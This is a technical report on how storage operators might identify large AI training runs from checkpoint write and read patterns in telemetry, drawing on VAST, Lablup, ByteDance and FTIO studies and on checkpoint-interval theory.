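File sizes can be more useful, because some software stores weights and optimizer state separately. For a three-billion-parameter model, Maurya and colleagues found that DeepSpeed put 5.8 GB of two-byte weights into 132 files and 35 GB of four-byte optimizer data into four. The second group is six times as large as the first, as expected if the run keeps 12 bytes of higher-precision weights and Adam moments for every two-byte weight. With Muon, which keeps eight bytes, the ratio would be four. An operator who could separate the two groups by file size could therefore estimate the bytes per parameter fairly well instead of guessing. This does not work if the software mixes both kinds of data in the same files or splits everything into files of equal size.

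PyTorch writes a small metadata file last. According to *Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP*, it lists the position and length of each parameter's data in the other files. If a save is interrupted, this index is missing, so the remaining files cannot be mistaken for a complete checkpoint. An operator who logs individual files may therefore see a burst of large ones followed by a very small one, which suggests that the save succeeded. DataStates-LLM similarly puts an index after the data, but within each file.

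The developer then has to decide what to do with older checkpoints. Mohan and colleagues found official PyTorch examples that overwrote the same file at every save, so a crash during a save could destroy the only copy. CheckFreq always writes to a new file and normally keeps two checkpoints, the last complete one and the one in progress. With this scheme, the amount of stored data rises by one checkpoint during a save and falls again when the software deletes the oldest.

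The Solar Open developers kept far more. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints, which would total about 680 TB at 1.3 TB each, while stored data grew by about 510 TB over the same period. Even if all the growth came from checkpoints, the developers must have deleted about a quarter of what they wrote. An operator who knew only how much the stored data had grown would have underestimated the amount written by about a quarter.

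### How much bandwidth a drain needs

Three quantities describe the timing of these writes. The interval is the time between the starts of two successive drains, the duration is the time that one drain takes, and the overlap is the share of the interval that the drain fills:

overlap = duration / interval

A drain moves the whole checkpoint within its duration, so its average bandwidth is the size divided by the duration. Since the duration equals the interval times the overlap,

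bandwidth = size / (interval × overlap)

If the overlap is the most a developer will accept, this is the minimum write bandwidth the storage system must provide. Developers have reason to keep the overlap low, because a checkpoint that is still draining may be lost if the machine holding it fails.

The 800-billion-parameter run that Lockwood examined spent 3.6 of every 40 minutes draining, an overlap of 9%. At 14 bytes per parameter the checkpoint was about 11.2 TB:

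11.2 TB / (2,400 seconds × 0.09) ≈ 52 GB/s

The result holds even if 14 bytes was the wrong figure for this model, because Lockwood used the same figure to work out the number of parameters.

The same checkpoint every 40 minutes would need very different bandwidths at other levels of overlap:

| Overlap | Duration of each drain | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 seconds | 467 GB/s |
| 9% | 3.6 minutes | 52 GB/s |
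| 50% | 20 minutes | 9.3 GB/s |
| 100% | 40 minutes | 4.7 GB/s |

With synchronous saves straight to shared storage, the GPUs would be idle until each save finished. A developer who wanted to lose no more than about 1% of training time would then need the bandwidth in the first row. With asynchronous saves, the GPUs keep working while the checkpoint is copied to shared storage, so a ninth of that bandwidth is enough.

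Lockwood also uses the formula to plan storage for new clusters. For a model of 405 billion parameters on 16,000 GPUs, he suggests saving every 15 minutes, a tenth of the average time between interruptions. With a 10% overlap and 14 bytes per parameter, the storage system would need to write 63 GB/s. That is more than in the 800-billion-parameter example, even though the model is half as large, because checkpoints are saved more than twice as often.

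### The height and the area of a burst

On a graph of bytes written per second, each drain appears as a block. Its height is the bandwidth, its width is the duration and its area is the checkpoint's size. A developer who saves asynchronously can use slower storage, which makes the block lower and wider but leaves its area unchanged.

But asynchronous saving does not by itself slow down the writes. Lockwood points out that checkpoints tend to use whatever bandwidth is available, and better software can make a drain faster. On the same Lustre system where the standard DeepSpeed save took 16.1 seconds to write one GPU's files, DataStates-LLM took 3.8 seconds, so its block would be narrower and taller. An operator therefore cannot tell from a block's height alone whether a save was asynchronous.

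Write bandwidth is no better a guide to the size of the model. NVIDIA's saves for Cosmos 3 Super took between 40 and 736 seconds, which NVIDIA attributes to large variations in the speed of the object store. The model was the same throughout, so the fastest save must have averaged about 18 times the bandwidth of the slowest. Across the 40 runs in Lockwood's 2025 survey, drains to shared storage ran at 50 to 200 GB/s, with no clear relation to the number of parameters.

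Lablup's records show that many other things can affect the height. The highest write rate during a save fell from about 43 to 31 GB/s over the period, although the amount each machine wrote stayed the same, and Lablup could not establish why. The storage system was rated for 250 GB/s, far more than any measured save used, but each write request took about two seconds on average and spent 93% of that time in a queue. The records came from the training machines and did not show whether the queue formed there, in the network or in the storage system.

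The measured write rate also depends on the interval over which it is averaged, although the total amount of data does not. Lablup recorded 30-second averages, so its records could show at most 43 GB/s for a 1.3 TB checkpoint, however fast the data arrived. Lablup estimates that a typical save in the main stage of training took 18 seconds, which implies about 72 GB/s. The one-minute averages that cloud providers commonly keep would show at most 22 GB/s for the same save.

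To estimate the size of a checkpoint, an operator should therefore add up all the bytes in the burst and ignore its peak. This requires the burst to have a clear beginning and end. In the 800-billion-parameter run, more than 36 minutes passed between the end of one drain and the start of the next, long enough for the gap to show even in per-minute records. If the overlap came close to 100%, each drain would run into the next, and the operator would see a steady flow of about 4.7 GB/s with no obvious place to start or stop counting.

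## Can a storage operator pick out training runs from its own records?

Adding up the bytes in a burst is useful only if the operator knows the burst was a checkpoint. Storage systems also receive dataset uploads, backups, logs and the output of other programs, and bandwidth records don't label which writes belong to a training run. The best evidence that operators can still find training runs comes from Lockwood at VAST Data, who identified hundreds of them from storage telemetry alone. However, he searched only clusters he already knew were for AI training. His results show that large runs leave a pattern software can find, but not how often other workloads leave the same pattern.

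### VAST's two surveys

Lockwood's first survey, published in October 2025, covered more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs on 18 clusters. Every run used more than 1,024 GPUs. The drains ran at 50 to 200 GB/s and were well separated in time, with a median overlap below 10% in almost every run. *LLM training in practice* (Lockwood, 2025), a workshop abstract, describes the clusters as including some of the world's largest AI training supercomputers.

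For the 2026 survey, Lockwood used an automatic procedure on a much larger set of records, covering 140,000 GPU-years of operation, and found 931 training jobs on 22 clusters at four cloud providers. The estimated model sizes ranged from 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters.

The operator first looks for moments when write bandwidth peaks and the amount of stored data grows. Requiring both excludes programs that keep rewriting the same files, because their writes add nothing to the total. It can also exclude real checkpoints if a run overwrites a single file at every save. This step requires frequent readings of the amount of stored data. If a service reports totals only once a day, as Amazon's S3 does, the operator would have to add up object sizes from request logs instead.

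Next, the procedure groups successive peaks whose spacing agrees to within a factor of 1.5, and discards groups that are too noisy. If peaks have been arriving every 10 minutes, one that comes after 14 minutes still fits the group, but one that comes after 20 does not. Finally, it joins groups into a job if their spacing agrees to within a factor of two and no break between them lasts seven days or more. A run that fails and resumes the next day therefore counts as one job.

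These rules would count Solar Open, a model whose training Lablup monitored, as two jobs. The median time between saves was 133.5 minutes in the main stage of training. It rose to 199 minutes when the developers began training on longer texts, then fell to 81.5 minutes when they lengthened the texts again. The first change, by a factor of 1.49, is just inside the limit for a single group, but the second, by a factor of 2.4, is too large even for the looser rule. Moving a run to another cluster would also split it. The 931 jobs therefore probably represent fewer than 931 models.

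### How clearly the bursts stand out

The median interval in the 2026 survey was 10 minutes and the median overlap was 10.8%. A job with both values would drain for about 65 seconds and then write little for almost nine minutes. Per-minute records would show two or three high readings followed by a longer series of low ones.

| Share of jobs with a lower overlap | Overlap | Length of each drain at a 10-minute interval |
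|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 8 seconds |
| 25% | 4.8% | 29 seconds |
| 50% | 10.8% | 65 seconds |
| 75% | 22.2% | 2.2 minutes |
| 95% | 44.4% | 4.4 minutes |

Only 39 of the 931 jobs spent more than half their time draining, and the highest overlap was 86%. But the procedure finds a job only if its drains appear as separate peaks. It would miss a run whose drains merged into a steady flow, so we can't conclude from the survey that such runs are rare.

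Overlap was also higher than in 2025, when almost every run had a median below 10%. Lockwood's slides don't explain the change, which may reflect the much larger and more varied set of jobs.

A run's other writes can fill the gaps between its checkpoints. Chen and colleagues describe ByteDance runs that saved logits (the raw scores a model produces before choosing its next token) to help engineers diagnose problems. In one large text run, each machine wrote about 2 GB of logits at every step, or every 8.3 seconds. Every 200 steps, it also wrote 7 GB of checkpoint data, which took about 26 seconds.

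Between two checkpoints, each machine therefore wrote nearly 400 GB of logits, more than 50 times its share of the checkpoint. If a checkpoint save fell entirely within one minute, the average write rate for that minute would rise by only about half. An operator who looked only at total bandwidth could easily miss the save, but one who could also see file names or sizes could separate checkpoints from logits. ByteDance's developers often turn logit saving off once a run is stable, so logits may obscure checkpoints during only parts of a run.

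### What the surveys leave untested

Lockwood restricted the search in ways that made training runs easier to find. He used only clusters that he knew were for training and that had more than 1,024 GPUs, and he kept only jobs with regular drains and a single user or customer. These choices suit a study of how much bandwidth checkpoints need, because they keep unrelated traffic out of the results, but they also mean that nobody can calculate an error rate from the surveys.

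Lockwood would have needed a list of all the training runs on those clusters, including those with irregular saves, to estimate the miss rate. He would also have needed to run the same procedure on customers who were doing something other than training to estimate the false-positive rate.

The false-positive rate matters a great deal if few customers train large models. As an invented example, suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 large customers do, and a detector flags nine of them along with 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 customers, about 50 of whom would not be training a large model. A detector that works well on training clusters might therefore be of little use across a whole cloud.

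Limiting the search to a single user also avoids having to separate runs that share storage. If one run saves every 10 minutes and another, starting three minutes later, saves every 14, the first bursts come at 0, 3, 10, 17, 20, 30 and 31 minutes. The gaps vary between one and ten minutes, so neither run forms a regular group. A cloud provider with separate records for each customer or bucket could avoid much of this mixing. It would still have trouble separating two runs by the same customer unless it could tell their files or machines apart.

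VAST sells storage, so it has a commercial interest in what people believe about checkpointing. But Lockwood mainly argues that training needs less bandwidth than other vendors suggest, and that conclusion doesn't depend on training runs being easy to recognize. The larger weakness is that he doesn't report checking the detected jobs against the customers' own training logs.

ByteDance may eventually supply data for such a check. Chen and colleagues collected 30,000 traces from training jobs over 90 days and plan to publish them after removing identifying details. Researchers could then run a detector on the traces without giving it the timings from the training software, and count how many real checkpoints it missed. They would still need records from other kinds of customers to count its false alarms.

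### Checking against a known training run

Lablup's study of Solar Open offers a partial check because the engineers knew what the cluster was doing. Lablup counted a save whenever the machines together wrote more than 20 GB/s, which gave a total of 523 checkpoints.

A rough calculation suggests that this simple rule missed few saves. Multiplying the number of saves in each stage by that stage's median interval gives about 1,185 hours of training, compared with the 1,294 hours Lablup reports. Some of the difference is time spent loading data or training after the last save before a failure. The rule also had little chance to produce false alarms, because one training run occupied most of the cluster almost all the time.

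The same threshold could miss saves in coarser records. If a 1.3 TB save were split evenly between two of Lablup's 30-second averages, each would show about 22 GB/s, just enough to count. With one-minute averages, the same split would show about 11 GB/s in each, and the save would go undetected. Adding up the bytes in neighboring readings would avoid this.

A fixed threshold would not transfer well to other clusters either. In 406 save bursts that Lablup analyzed in detail, the average write rate was 40.1 GB/s, or 16.0% of the storage system's rated maximum. In Lockwood's survey, a typical job peaked at about 40% of what its storage could handle. A rule that ignored writes below a quarter of the maximum would have caught the typical VAST job but missed Solar Open.

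Lablup's evidence is only partly independent of VAST's. VAST made the storage system and was one of five organizations that operated the cluster. But Lablup took its measurements on the training machines, while Lockwood used VAST's telemetry, so an error in VAST's monitoring could not explain both results.

### Reads when a run restarts

Restarts give operators another sign to look for, because the machines must load a checkpoint before training can resume. Lockwood combined the records of 733 restarts by lining them up at the start and rescaling time so that every job had the same checkpoint interval. He then calculated how likely a burst was at each point. Combining the records largely removes traffic peculiar to one job, so features common to many jobs stand out. Writes came in regular bursts, while reads came in a single burst at the start.

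Lockwood selected jobs with regular drains, so the regular writes were bound to appear. The read burst is better evidence because he did not list it among his selection criteria. However, he does not explain in the slides how he dated the restarts, and the burst would be less convincing if he used reads to do so.

Machines usually load too little data during training to produce more bursts. In one of ByteDance's text runs, each machine read about 10 MB of training data per 14-second step. In each of the five runs for which Chen and colleagues give figures, a machine read at least 60 times as much from the checkpoint on a restart as it wrote in one save. In one multimodal run, which trained on images and video as well as text, the ratio was 250.

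Solar Open's restarts were also easy to spot. Lablup measured 20 of them and found an average read rate of 150.8 GB/s, or 21.5% of the storage system's rated maximum of 700 GB/s. Loading took 33 minutes on average, compared with an estimated 18 seconds for a typical save. At 150.8 GB/s, the machines could have read one copy of the checkpoint in about nine seconds, so most of the traffic must have been training data or repeated reads of the same parameters by different machines. Reads fell almost to zero after loading because the machines kept the training data in memory.

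In 86% of Lockwood's jobs, writes came closer than reads to the storage system's limits, and a typical job's peak read rate was only about 6% of the maximum. When a run restarts, efficient software can read one copy of the checkpoint from shared storage and pass it between machines over the cluster's network, so the read burst may be no larger than a single checkpoint. Some restarts may produce no burst at all if usable copies survive on the training machines.

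The timing of the read is therefore more informative than its size. If the drains stop, the same machines read a large amount of data, and drains of the same size then resume, a program has probably recovered from a saved state. An operator with request logs could confirm this by checking whether the machines read the files they wrote in their last complete drain. Scientific simulations also restart this way, so the sequence alone does not prove that the program was training an AI model.

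Reads can reveal training attempts that end before their first save. While debugging one ByteDance run, engineers restarted the job four times within 111 minutes, and each restart spent about five minutes downloading a checkpoint. The job normally saved every 200 steps, or about every 64 minutes. At most one of those attempts could have lasted long enough to write a checkpoint, so writes alone would have shown little of this activity.

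Regular reads in the middle of a run can come from testing the model. ByteDance typically tests a model every 1,000 steps, and in one example the test began by reading 2.6 TB of checkpoint data from another data center. An operator who looked only at total reads might mistake this for a restart. But network addresses would show that the requests came from different machines than the ones training the model, and the training run would keep writing checkpoints during the test.

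### Measuring regularity with a Fourier transform

Lockwood's procedure has to identify individual bursts before it can measure their spacing. Another approach is to search the whole bandwidth record for a repeating pattern. Scientific computing centers have an older reason to do this: to stop programs from slowing each other down by writing to shared storage at the same time. For this purpose, Liu, Gunasekaran and colleagues worked on recognizing programs from storage server traces in *Automatic Identification of Application I/O Signatures from Noisy Server-Side Traces*.

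FTIO, a method that Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques*, uses the discrete Fourier transform. This is a calculation that breaks a record down into waves of different frequencies. Suppose an operator has *N* evenly spaced readings of write bandwidth, *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁ with *n* = *N*, covering Δ*t* seconds. For each whole number *k*, the transform calculates

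*X*(*k*) = Σ *x*(*j*) · e^(−2πi*kj*/*N*), summed over the readings *j* = 0 to *N* − 1

The size of *X*(*k*) measures how strongly the bandwidth rises and falls in *k* equal cycles over the whole record. A large value suggests that bursts come every Δ*t*/*k* seconds.

FTIO ignores *k* = 0, which represents only the average bandwidth. For every other frequency it squares the size of *X*(*k*) and divides by *N* to get the power, *p*(*k*), and then calculates a Z-score:

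*z*(*k*) = (*p*(*k*) − average power) / standard deviation of the power

A frequency is a candidate if its Z-score is at least 3 and at least 80% of the highest score. If there is one candidate, FTIO reports its period. If there are two, it uses the stronger and classifies the record as periodic but somewhat variable. If there are none, or more than two, it classifies the record as probably not periodic. Short regular bursts also produce power at two times the basic frequency, four times and so on, so FTIO discards these higher candidates.

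It then calculates a confidence score for the result by dividing the chosen frequency's Z-score by each of two sums and averaging the two quotients. The first sum includes all Z-scores of at least 3, and the second includes all Z-scores within 80% of the highest.

Tarraf and colleagues demonstrated FTIO with IOR, a program for testing storage systems. They ran IOR with 9,216 processes and eight rounds of writing and reading, with settings fixed in advance, and analyzed 781 seconds of records sampled ten times per second. FTIO found a period of 111.67 seconds with a confidence of 60.5%.

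The answer is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The method can return only the length of the record divided by a whole number, which here was seven. The nearest other possible answers were 130 seconds (dividing by six) and 98 seconds (dividing by eight). With a longer record, the possible answers would be closer together.

The confidence score of 60.5% is the average of two fractions, not the probability that the program is periodic. The second fraction was 1 because no other frequency reached 80% of the highest Z-score, so the first must have been 0.21. Any record in which no other frequency reaches that threshold will score above 50%, however small the first fraction is.

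FTIO can also check its estimate with autocorrelation, which compares the record with a copy of itself shifted in time. A good match at a certain shift suggests that the pattern repeats at that interval. For the IOR test, autocorrelation gave 104.8 seconds, which was close enough to the first estimate to raise the combined confidence to 86.5%.

The paper's headline figure, a mean error below 11%, is the error in FTIO's estimate of the period's length, not the share of programs it misclassifies. The tests behind it used artificial records, which Tarraf and colleagues assembled from real bursts of writing by 32 processes with idle time in between, and none involved AI training. When the processes started writing at different times, the mean error reached 11%, and the error reached 100% in extreme cases. When the idle time varied widely, the median error rose as high as 33%.

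Occasional large writes can also hide a regular pattern. Tarraf and colleagues ran FTIO on the write record of a turbulence simulation that usually wrote about 7 GB at a time. FTIO found no period in the full record of 86,000 seconds (about 24 hours), partly because of two irregular writes of about 30 GB near the end. When they used only the first 56,000 seconds, it found a period of 77 minutes with 85.4% confidence. An operator looking for training runs would also do better to analyze several shorter stretches of the record, since a developer may change the checkpoint interval or export extra copies partway through a run.

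An operator also needs at least two readings per cycle to detect a repeating pattern. One-minute records can therefore reveal intervals of two minutes or more, well below the 10-minute median in Lockwood's survey. Hourly records could reveal only intervals longer than two hours, and the interval in Solar Open's main stage is only slightly longer than that.

Some analyses discard this detail to save time. In *Classifying Temporal Characteristics of Job I/O Using Machine Learning Techniques*, Betke and Kunkel (2021) grouped a million jobs at the German Climate Computing Center. The center recorded storage activity every five seconds, but they averaged it over ten-minute segments, so the activity of a run that saved every ten minutes would have looked almost constant.

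Boito, Teylo and colleagues ran a much larger test of FTIO in *A Deep Look Into the Temporal I/O Behavior of HPC Applications*, using more than 440,000 scientific computing records from four systems. Among jobs with at least three bursts, they found periodic reads or writes in 7% to 26%, depending on the system. On the two systems where they looked separately at the largest and longest jobs, the shares were 31% and 52%. The confidence score did not separate periodic jobs from others, because most jobs with a detected period scored above 50%.

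An operator would be most likely to confuse those large jobs with AI training. A regular interval can therefore narrow the search, but the operator also needs to know the size of the bursts, the number of machines involved and what happens after a restart.

Software can also sort records by their overall shape. In *Fast and Actionable Classification of HPC I/O Time Series*, Gonthier, Teylo and colleagues (2026) divided each record into short windows and gave each window a symbol for its pattern and bandwidth. They grouped jobs with similar sequences of symbols, such as those that wrote throughout or only at the end. On one machine with two eight-core processors, the faster version of their method grouped 582,316 records in 8.3 minutes, so computing time is unlikely to stop a provider from screening all its customers.

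But the method stretches or compresses every record to the same length, which hides the time between bursts, and Gonthier and colleagues recommend using FTIO alongside it. The resulting groups also have no labels, so a provider would need examples from customers whose work it already knew to tell which ones contain AI training.

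## What does the time between checkpoints reveal?

A regular interval between checkpoints helps an operator find a training run, but the length of the interval is a poor guide to cluster size. In theory, a short interval should indicate a large cluster, because larger clusters fail more often and developers should save more often when failures are frequent. But few developers seem to set the interval this way, and the theory also depends on how long each save holds up training, which shared storage does not record. An operator can learn more from changes in the interval during a run than from the interval's length.

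### The best interval in theory

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work a run has to repeat after a failure. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) approximates the interval that best balances the two. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result in a few lines.

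Let *M* be the average time between failures, *T* the interval between saves, and δ the time for which each save stops training. Between two failures, the run saves about *M*/*T* times and loses δ each time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so the run then has to repeat *T*/2 of work. It also needs some time *R* to restart, which does not depend on the interval. For each failure,

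lost time = *M*δ/*T* + *T*/2 + *R*

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

−*M*δ/*T*² + 1/2 = 0, so *T* = √(2δ*M*)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule. Daly's *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006) gives a more accurate answer by accounting more fully for the time lost to checkpointing and failures.

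For example, Lockwood planned storage for a 405-billion-parameter model with an average of 150 minutes between interruptions. If each save stopped training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 0.5 × 150), or about 12 minutes. In every 150 minutes, the run would lose about six minutes to saving and six to repeated work, together 8% of its time.

### From the interval to the number of machines

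An observer who knew δ could turn the rule around to get *M* = *T*²/(2δ). If each machine fails *r* times a day, independently of the others, a job on *N* machines fails *Nr* times a day. With *M* in days, the number of machines is therefore

*N* = 1/(*rM*) = 2δ/(*rT*²)

If all developers followed the rule, the largest clusters would stand out by how often they save. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure in less than half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) projects a failure every 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 GPUs. If each save stalled training for 30 seconds, such a job should save about every four minutes.

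But the failure rate *r* varies a lot between clusters. Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters built to the same design, and the first failed almost three times as often as the second. The table compares both clusters with the Llama 3 and Solar Open runs, assuming eight GPUs per machine.

| Cluster or run | Failures per 1,000 machine-days | Average time between failures on 16,384 GPUs |
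|---|---|---|
| Meta's first research cluster | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Meta's second research cluster | 2.3 | 5.0 hours |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Solar Open | 7.1 | 1.6 hours |

The counts aren't strictly comparable because Solar Open's include some runs that people stopped on purpose. Even so, an observer who somehow knew that a job failed every five hours would estimate 6,000 GPUs using the first Meta cluster's rate and 16,000 using the second's. The rate also changes over time. On the first cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days as engineers fixed some faults and new ones appeared.

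### The cost that storage does not record

The δ in the rule is the time for which training stops. With asynchronous saving, this is typically only seconds, according to Saxena and colleagues at NVIDIA. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, applies Young's formula with δ as the extra time a training step takes when it includes a save. The training software can measure this extra time, but a storage operator sees only the drain, which can last much longer.

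Using the drain's duration in place of the stall's can produce a very different answer. The 800-billion-parameter run in Lockwood's first survey drained for 3.6 minutes out of every 40. If training stalled for all 3.6 minutes, the rule would imply a failure every 3.7 hours, or about 8,000 GPUs at the first Meta cluster's failure rate. If the real stall was five seconds, it would imply a failure every 160 hours and fewer than 200 GPUs. Every run in that survey used more than 1,024 GPUs, so the second answer must be wrong. The first is plausible only because it treats the drain's duration as the stall's.

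Node-local copies can also reduce how often a run has to recover from shared storage. Lockwood points out that most failures affect a single GPU or network link and leave the copies on the machines intact. He cites Meta's finding that only about 5% of the failures in its Llama training disabled a whole machine. If the run can recover from all the others without shared storage, it needs shared storage every 50 hours instead of every 150 minutes. If the run loses 30 seconds to each drain, the best interval between drains rises from 12 minutes to 55. *Leto* makes the same kind of adjustment in some of its experiments by counting only the failures that force the job to load a checkpoint.

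If a drain takes almost no GPU time, the Young/Daly rule gives an interval close to zero, and other limits, such as storage speed and capacity, have to determine the schedule. Lockwood therefore expected the interval to be related to the failure rate but not to follow the rule.

### What developers choose instead

Developers gain little from finding the exact best interval. An interval twice or half as long increases the total time lost to saving and repeated work by only a quarter. In the 150-minute example, the loss would rise from 8% of the run's time to 10%. The difference is smaller when failures are rarer or saves are faster.

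A round number is therefore often good enough. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs on Meta's research clusters typically saved once an hour. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, also from Meta, plots the trade-off between stalls and repeated work, but its benchmark jobs all saved every 30 or 60 minutes. Those jobs ranged from eight to 256 GPUs. If stalls and failure rates per GPU were equal, the best interval under the rule would have been almost six times as long for the smallest job as for the largest.

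Lockwood's rule of thumb sets the time between checkpoints to a tenth of the average time between failures, a fraction he calls relatively arbitrary. Doubling the number of machines halves that interval under his rule but shortens it by only 29% under Young/Daly. To infer the number of machines from the interval, an observer would have to know which rule the developer used, if any.

Many developers schedule checkpoints by training steps instead of minutes. Chen and colleagues give the schedules of five ByteDance runs, which they chose to represent the company's main workloads. Four of the five saved every 200 steps.

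| ByteDance run | Steps between saves | Time per step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text model | 200 | 8.27 s | 28 minutes |
| Multimodal model with all data types ("omni") | 200 | 14.39 s | 48 minutes |
| Large multimodal model | 200 | 18.17 s | 61 minutes |
| Small multimodal model | 200 | 19.20 s | 64 minutes |
| Small text model | 500 | 14.03 s | 117 minutes |

Among the four runs that saved every 200 steps, the longest interval between checkpoints is more than twice the shortest because their steps took different amounts of time. The time per step depends on the model, the batch size and the speed of the cluster, none of which has a fixed relation to the failure rate.

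### One run that followed the rule and one that did not

Some developers calculate the interval. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes how the engineers set it for Ling-1T, which has a trillion parameters. They added up the time lost each day to saves and to work repeated after failures, then found the interval that minimized the total. This gave them the Young/Daly rule in different notation and an interval of 48 minutes.

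The report gives a save time of 30 seconds. If the engineers used that figure, the rule implies one failure every 38 hours. At the failure rate of Meta's second cluster, that would mean about 2,100 GPUs, close to the 2,016 on which the team measured the training software's performance. At the first cluster's rate, it would mean about 770.

So the inversion can work, but only for an observer who knows that the developer followed the rule, how long each save stopped training, and how often the machines failed. A change in the same run shows how not knowing the save time can mislead an observer. Each save originally took 269 seconds, largely because one process rebuilt an index of the checkpoint every time. The engineers cut this to 30 seconds by storing the index and reusing it. Saving fell from 2.43% to 0.82% of total training time, which implies that the interval between saves went from about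 three hours to about one. The rule predicts this threefold drop when the save time falls to a ninth. An observer who assumed that the save time had stayed the same would have concluded that the cluster had become nine times as large.

Lablup's records of Solar Open give a less favorable test. The run used 60 machines throughout and failed about every 56 hours. Lablup estimated the cost of a save from the length of the write burst and compared the actual interval with the best one under the rule. Working backwards from the same figures, with the correct failure rate, gives the number of machines an observer would have inferred:

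| Length of training texts | Actual interval | Estimated save time | Best interval under the rule | Machines implied (actual: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 133.5 minutes | 18 s | 45 minutes | 7 |
| 32,000 tokens | 199 minutes | 32 s | 60 minutes | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens | 81.5 minutes | 30 s | 58 minutes | 30 |

The errors are large because the formula squares the interval, so an interval three times too long makes the estimated cluster size nine times too small. The true stalls may also have been shorter than the write bursts, which would make the estimates even lower. The developers lost little time by using a long interval. In the first stage, saving and repeated work took 2.2% of training time, and the minimum possible was about 1.3%.

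### How little of the variation cluster size explains

Lockwood tested the relationship on a larger scale, using the 931 training jobs he had found in VAST's storage telemetry. He calculated how much of the variation in checkpoint intervals each of several factors could explain by itself. The figures below are adjusted because a factor with many categories, such as cluster identity, will match some of the variation by chance.

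| Factor | Share of variation in the interval |
|---|---|
| Which of 22 clusters ran the job | 16% |
| Model size | 8% |
| Which of four cloud providers ran the cluster | 7% |
| Number of GPUs in the cluster | 2% |

The factors overlap, so these shares cannot be added together. Lockwood puts the unexplained share at 63% and concludes that users seem to choose their intervals arbitrarily.

Larger clusters had slightly shorter intervals, as the theory predicts, but the relationship was so weak that knowing one would hardly help in guessing the other. Larger models tended to have longer intervals, whereas an observer might expect shorter ones because larger models need more GPUs and their training runs should therefore fail more often. One possible reason is that larger checkpoints take longer to save.

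The 2% figure probably understates how much the failure rate matters. Lockwood used the number of GPUs in the whole cluster, but a job on a quarter of the machines would fail only about a quarter as often as one on all of them. Leaving out the smaller clusters also reduced the range of sizes, which makes any relationship harder to detect. A fairer test would use each job's own GPU count and failure record, though a storage operator trying to estimate cluster size from the interval would not have the failure record either.

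The cluster is the strongest of these factors, which may partly reflect the habits of the people using it. Lockwood lists hardware, usage policies and human choices as possible explanations but does not separate them. If habits matter, an operator could treat the same checkpoint interval in two jobs as weak evidence that they belong to the same team.

### Starts, stops and restarts

Drain times are better evidence of when a run began and ended. The first drain and the read burst before it show roughly when the run began, and the last drain shows when it ended to within about one checkpoint interval. For the large ByteDance text model, that would be within half an hour.

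How soon a run stops after a save can also suggest why it stopped. Lablup matched 23 abnormal endings of Solar Open sessions with the last save before each. When people stopped a session themselves, they tended to do so within a few minutes after a save, so that little work was lost. Unexpected failures often came two or three hours after the last save. One stop soon after a save could be a coincidence, but several in a row would suggest that someone chose when to stop the run.

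After a restart, the time to the next drain shows how much work the run lost. Suppose a run saves every 200 steps and fails 150 steps after its last drain. If it restarts from that drain, it trains for another 200 steps before the next one. If it recovers from a newer copy on the training machines, the next drain may come after only 50 steps. An operator who saw drains arriving early after restarts could infer that the customer kept newer copies outside shared storage.

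Restarts may also come at regular intervals. Solar Open's scheduling software waited about 10 minutes after a failure before trying again, and the typical gap between automatic attempts was 11 minutes. When people restarted the job by hand, the gap ranged from zero to 430 minutes. A series of read bursts at short, equal intervals would therefore point to automatic retries, if each attempt lasted long enough to start loading data.

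Counting restarts is also a better way to estimate cluster size than inferring it from the interval between checkpoints. Solar Open had 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours of training, which implies 66 or 182 machines at the failure rates of Meta's two clusters. The first estimate is close to the true figure of 60 and the second is about three times that figure, but both are more useful than the estimate of seven from the main stage's checkpoint interval. However, a storage operator that has network addresses could often just count the machines that connected.

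### Step time and changes of phase

When a developer saves after a fixed number of steps, the time between saves also indicates training speed. During Solar Open's main stage, the intervals had a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes, or 4% of the median. If every step had slowed by 10%, the interval would have grown by about 13 minutes, enough to notice after a few saves. Lablup's own monitoring did not record the time of individual steps, so its engineers discovered slow machines only when they compared the speeds of different sessions.

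Short slowdowns are harder to detect this way. *MCCL* cites a finding that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A slowdown of that length would cover two or three checkpoint intervals in the large ByteDance text run, but only about half an interval in Solar Open's main stage. If it slowed Solar Open's training by 10%, it would add about seven minutes to the interval, which is not much more than the normal variation.

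The absolute time per step is less certain, because the operator doesn't know how many steps separate two saves. An interval of 1,654 seconds could mean 100 steps of 16.5 seconds, 200 of 8.3 or 500 of 3.3. The operator can still estimate relative changes in step time as long as the number of steps between saves stays the same. If a developer instead saves after a fixed amount of time, the interval will stay almost constant even when training slows down.

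A lasting change in the interval between checkpoints may mark a new phase of training, as it did each time Solar Open's developers moved to longer texts. Checkpoint size stayed about the same, so it would not have shown when these phases began. Lablup counted 466 saves in the first phase, 36 in the second and 21 in the third. At the median intervals, these correspond to about 43 days, five days and just over one day.

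When the developers lengthened the texts from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, they cut the number of texts per batch from 13,440 to 1,440. Each step processed slightly fewer tokens, but the time between checkpoints rose by half. Lablup attributes this to longer steps. The model compares each token with the others in its text, so the work per token grows with the length of the text.

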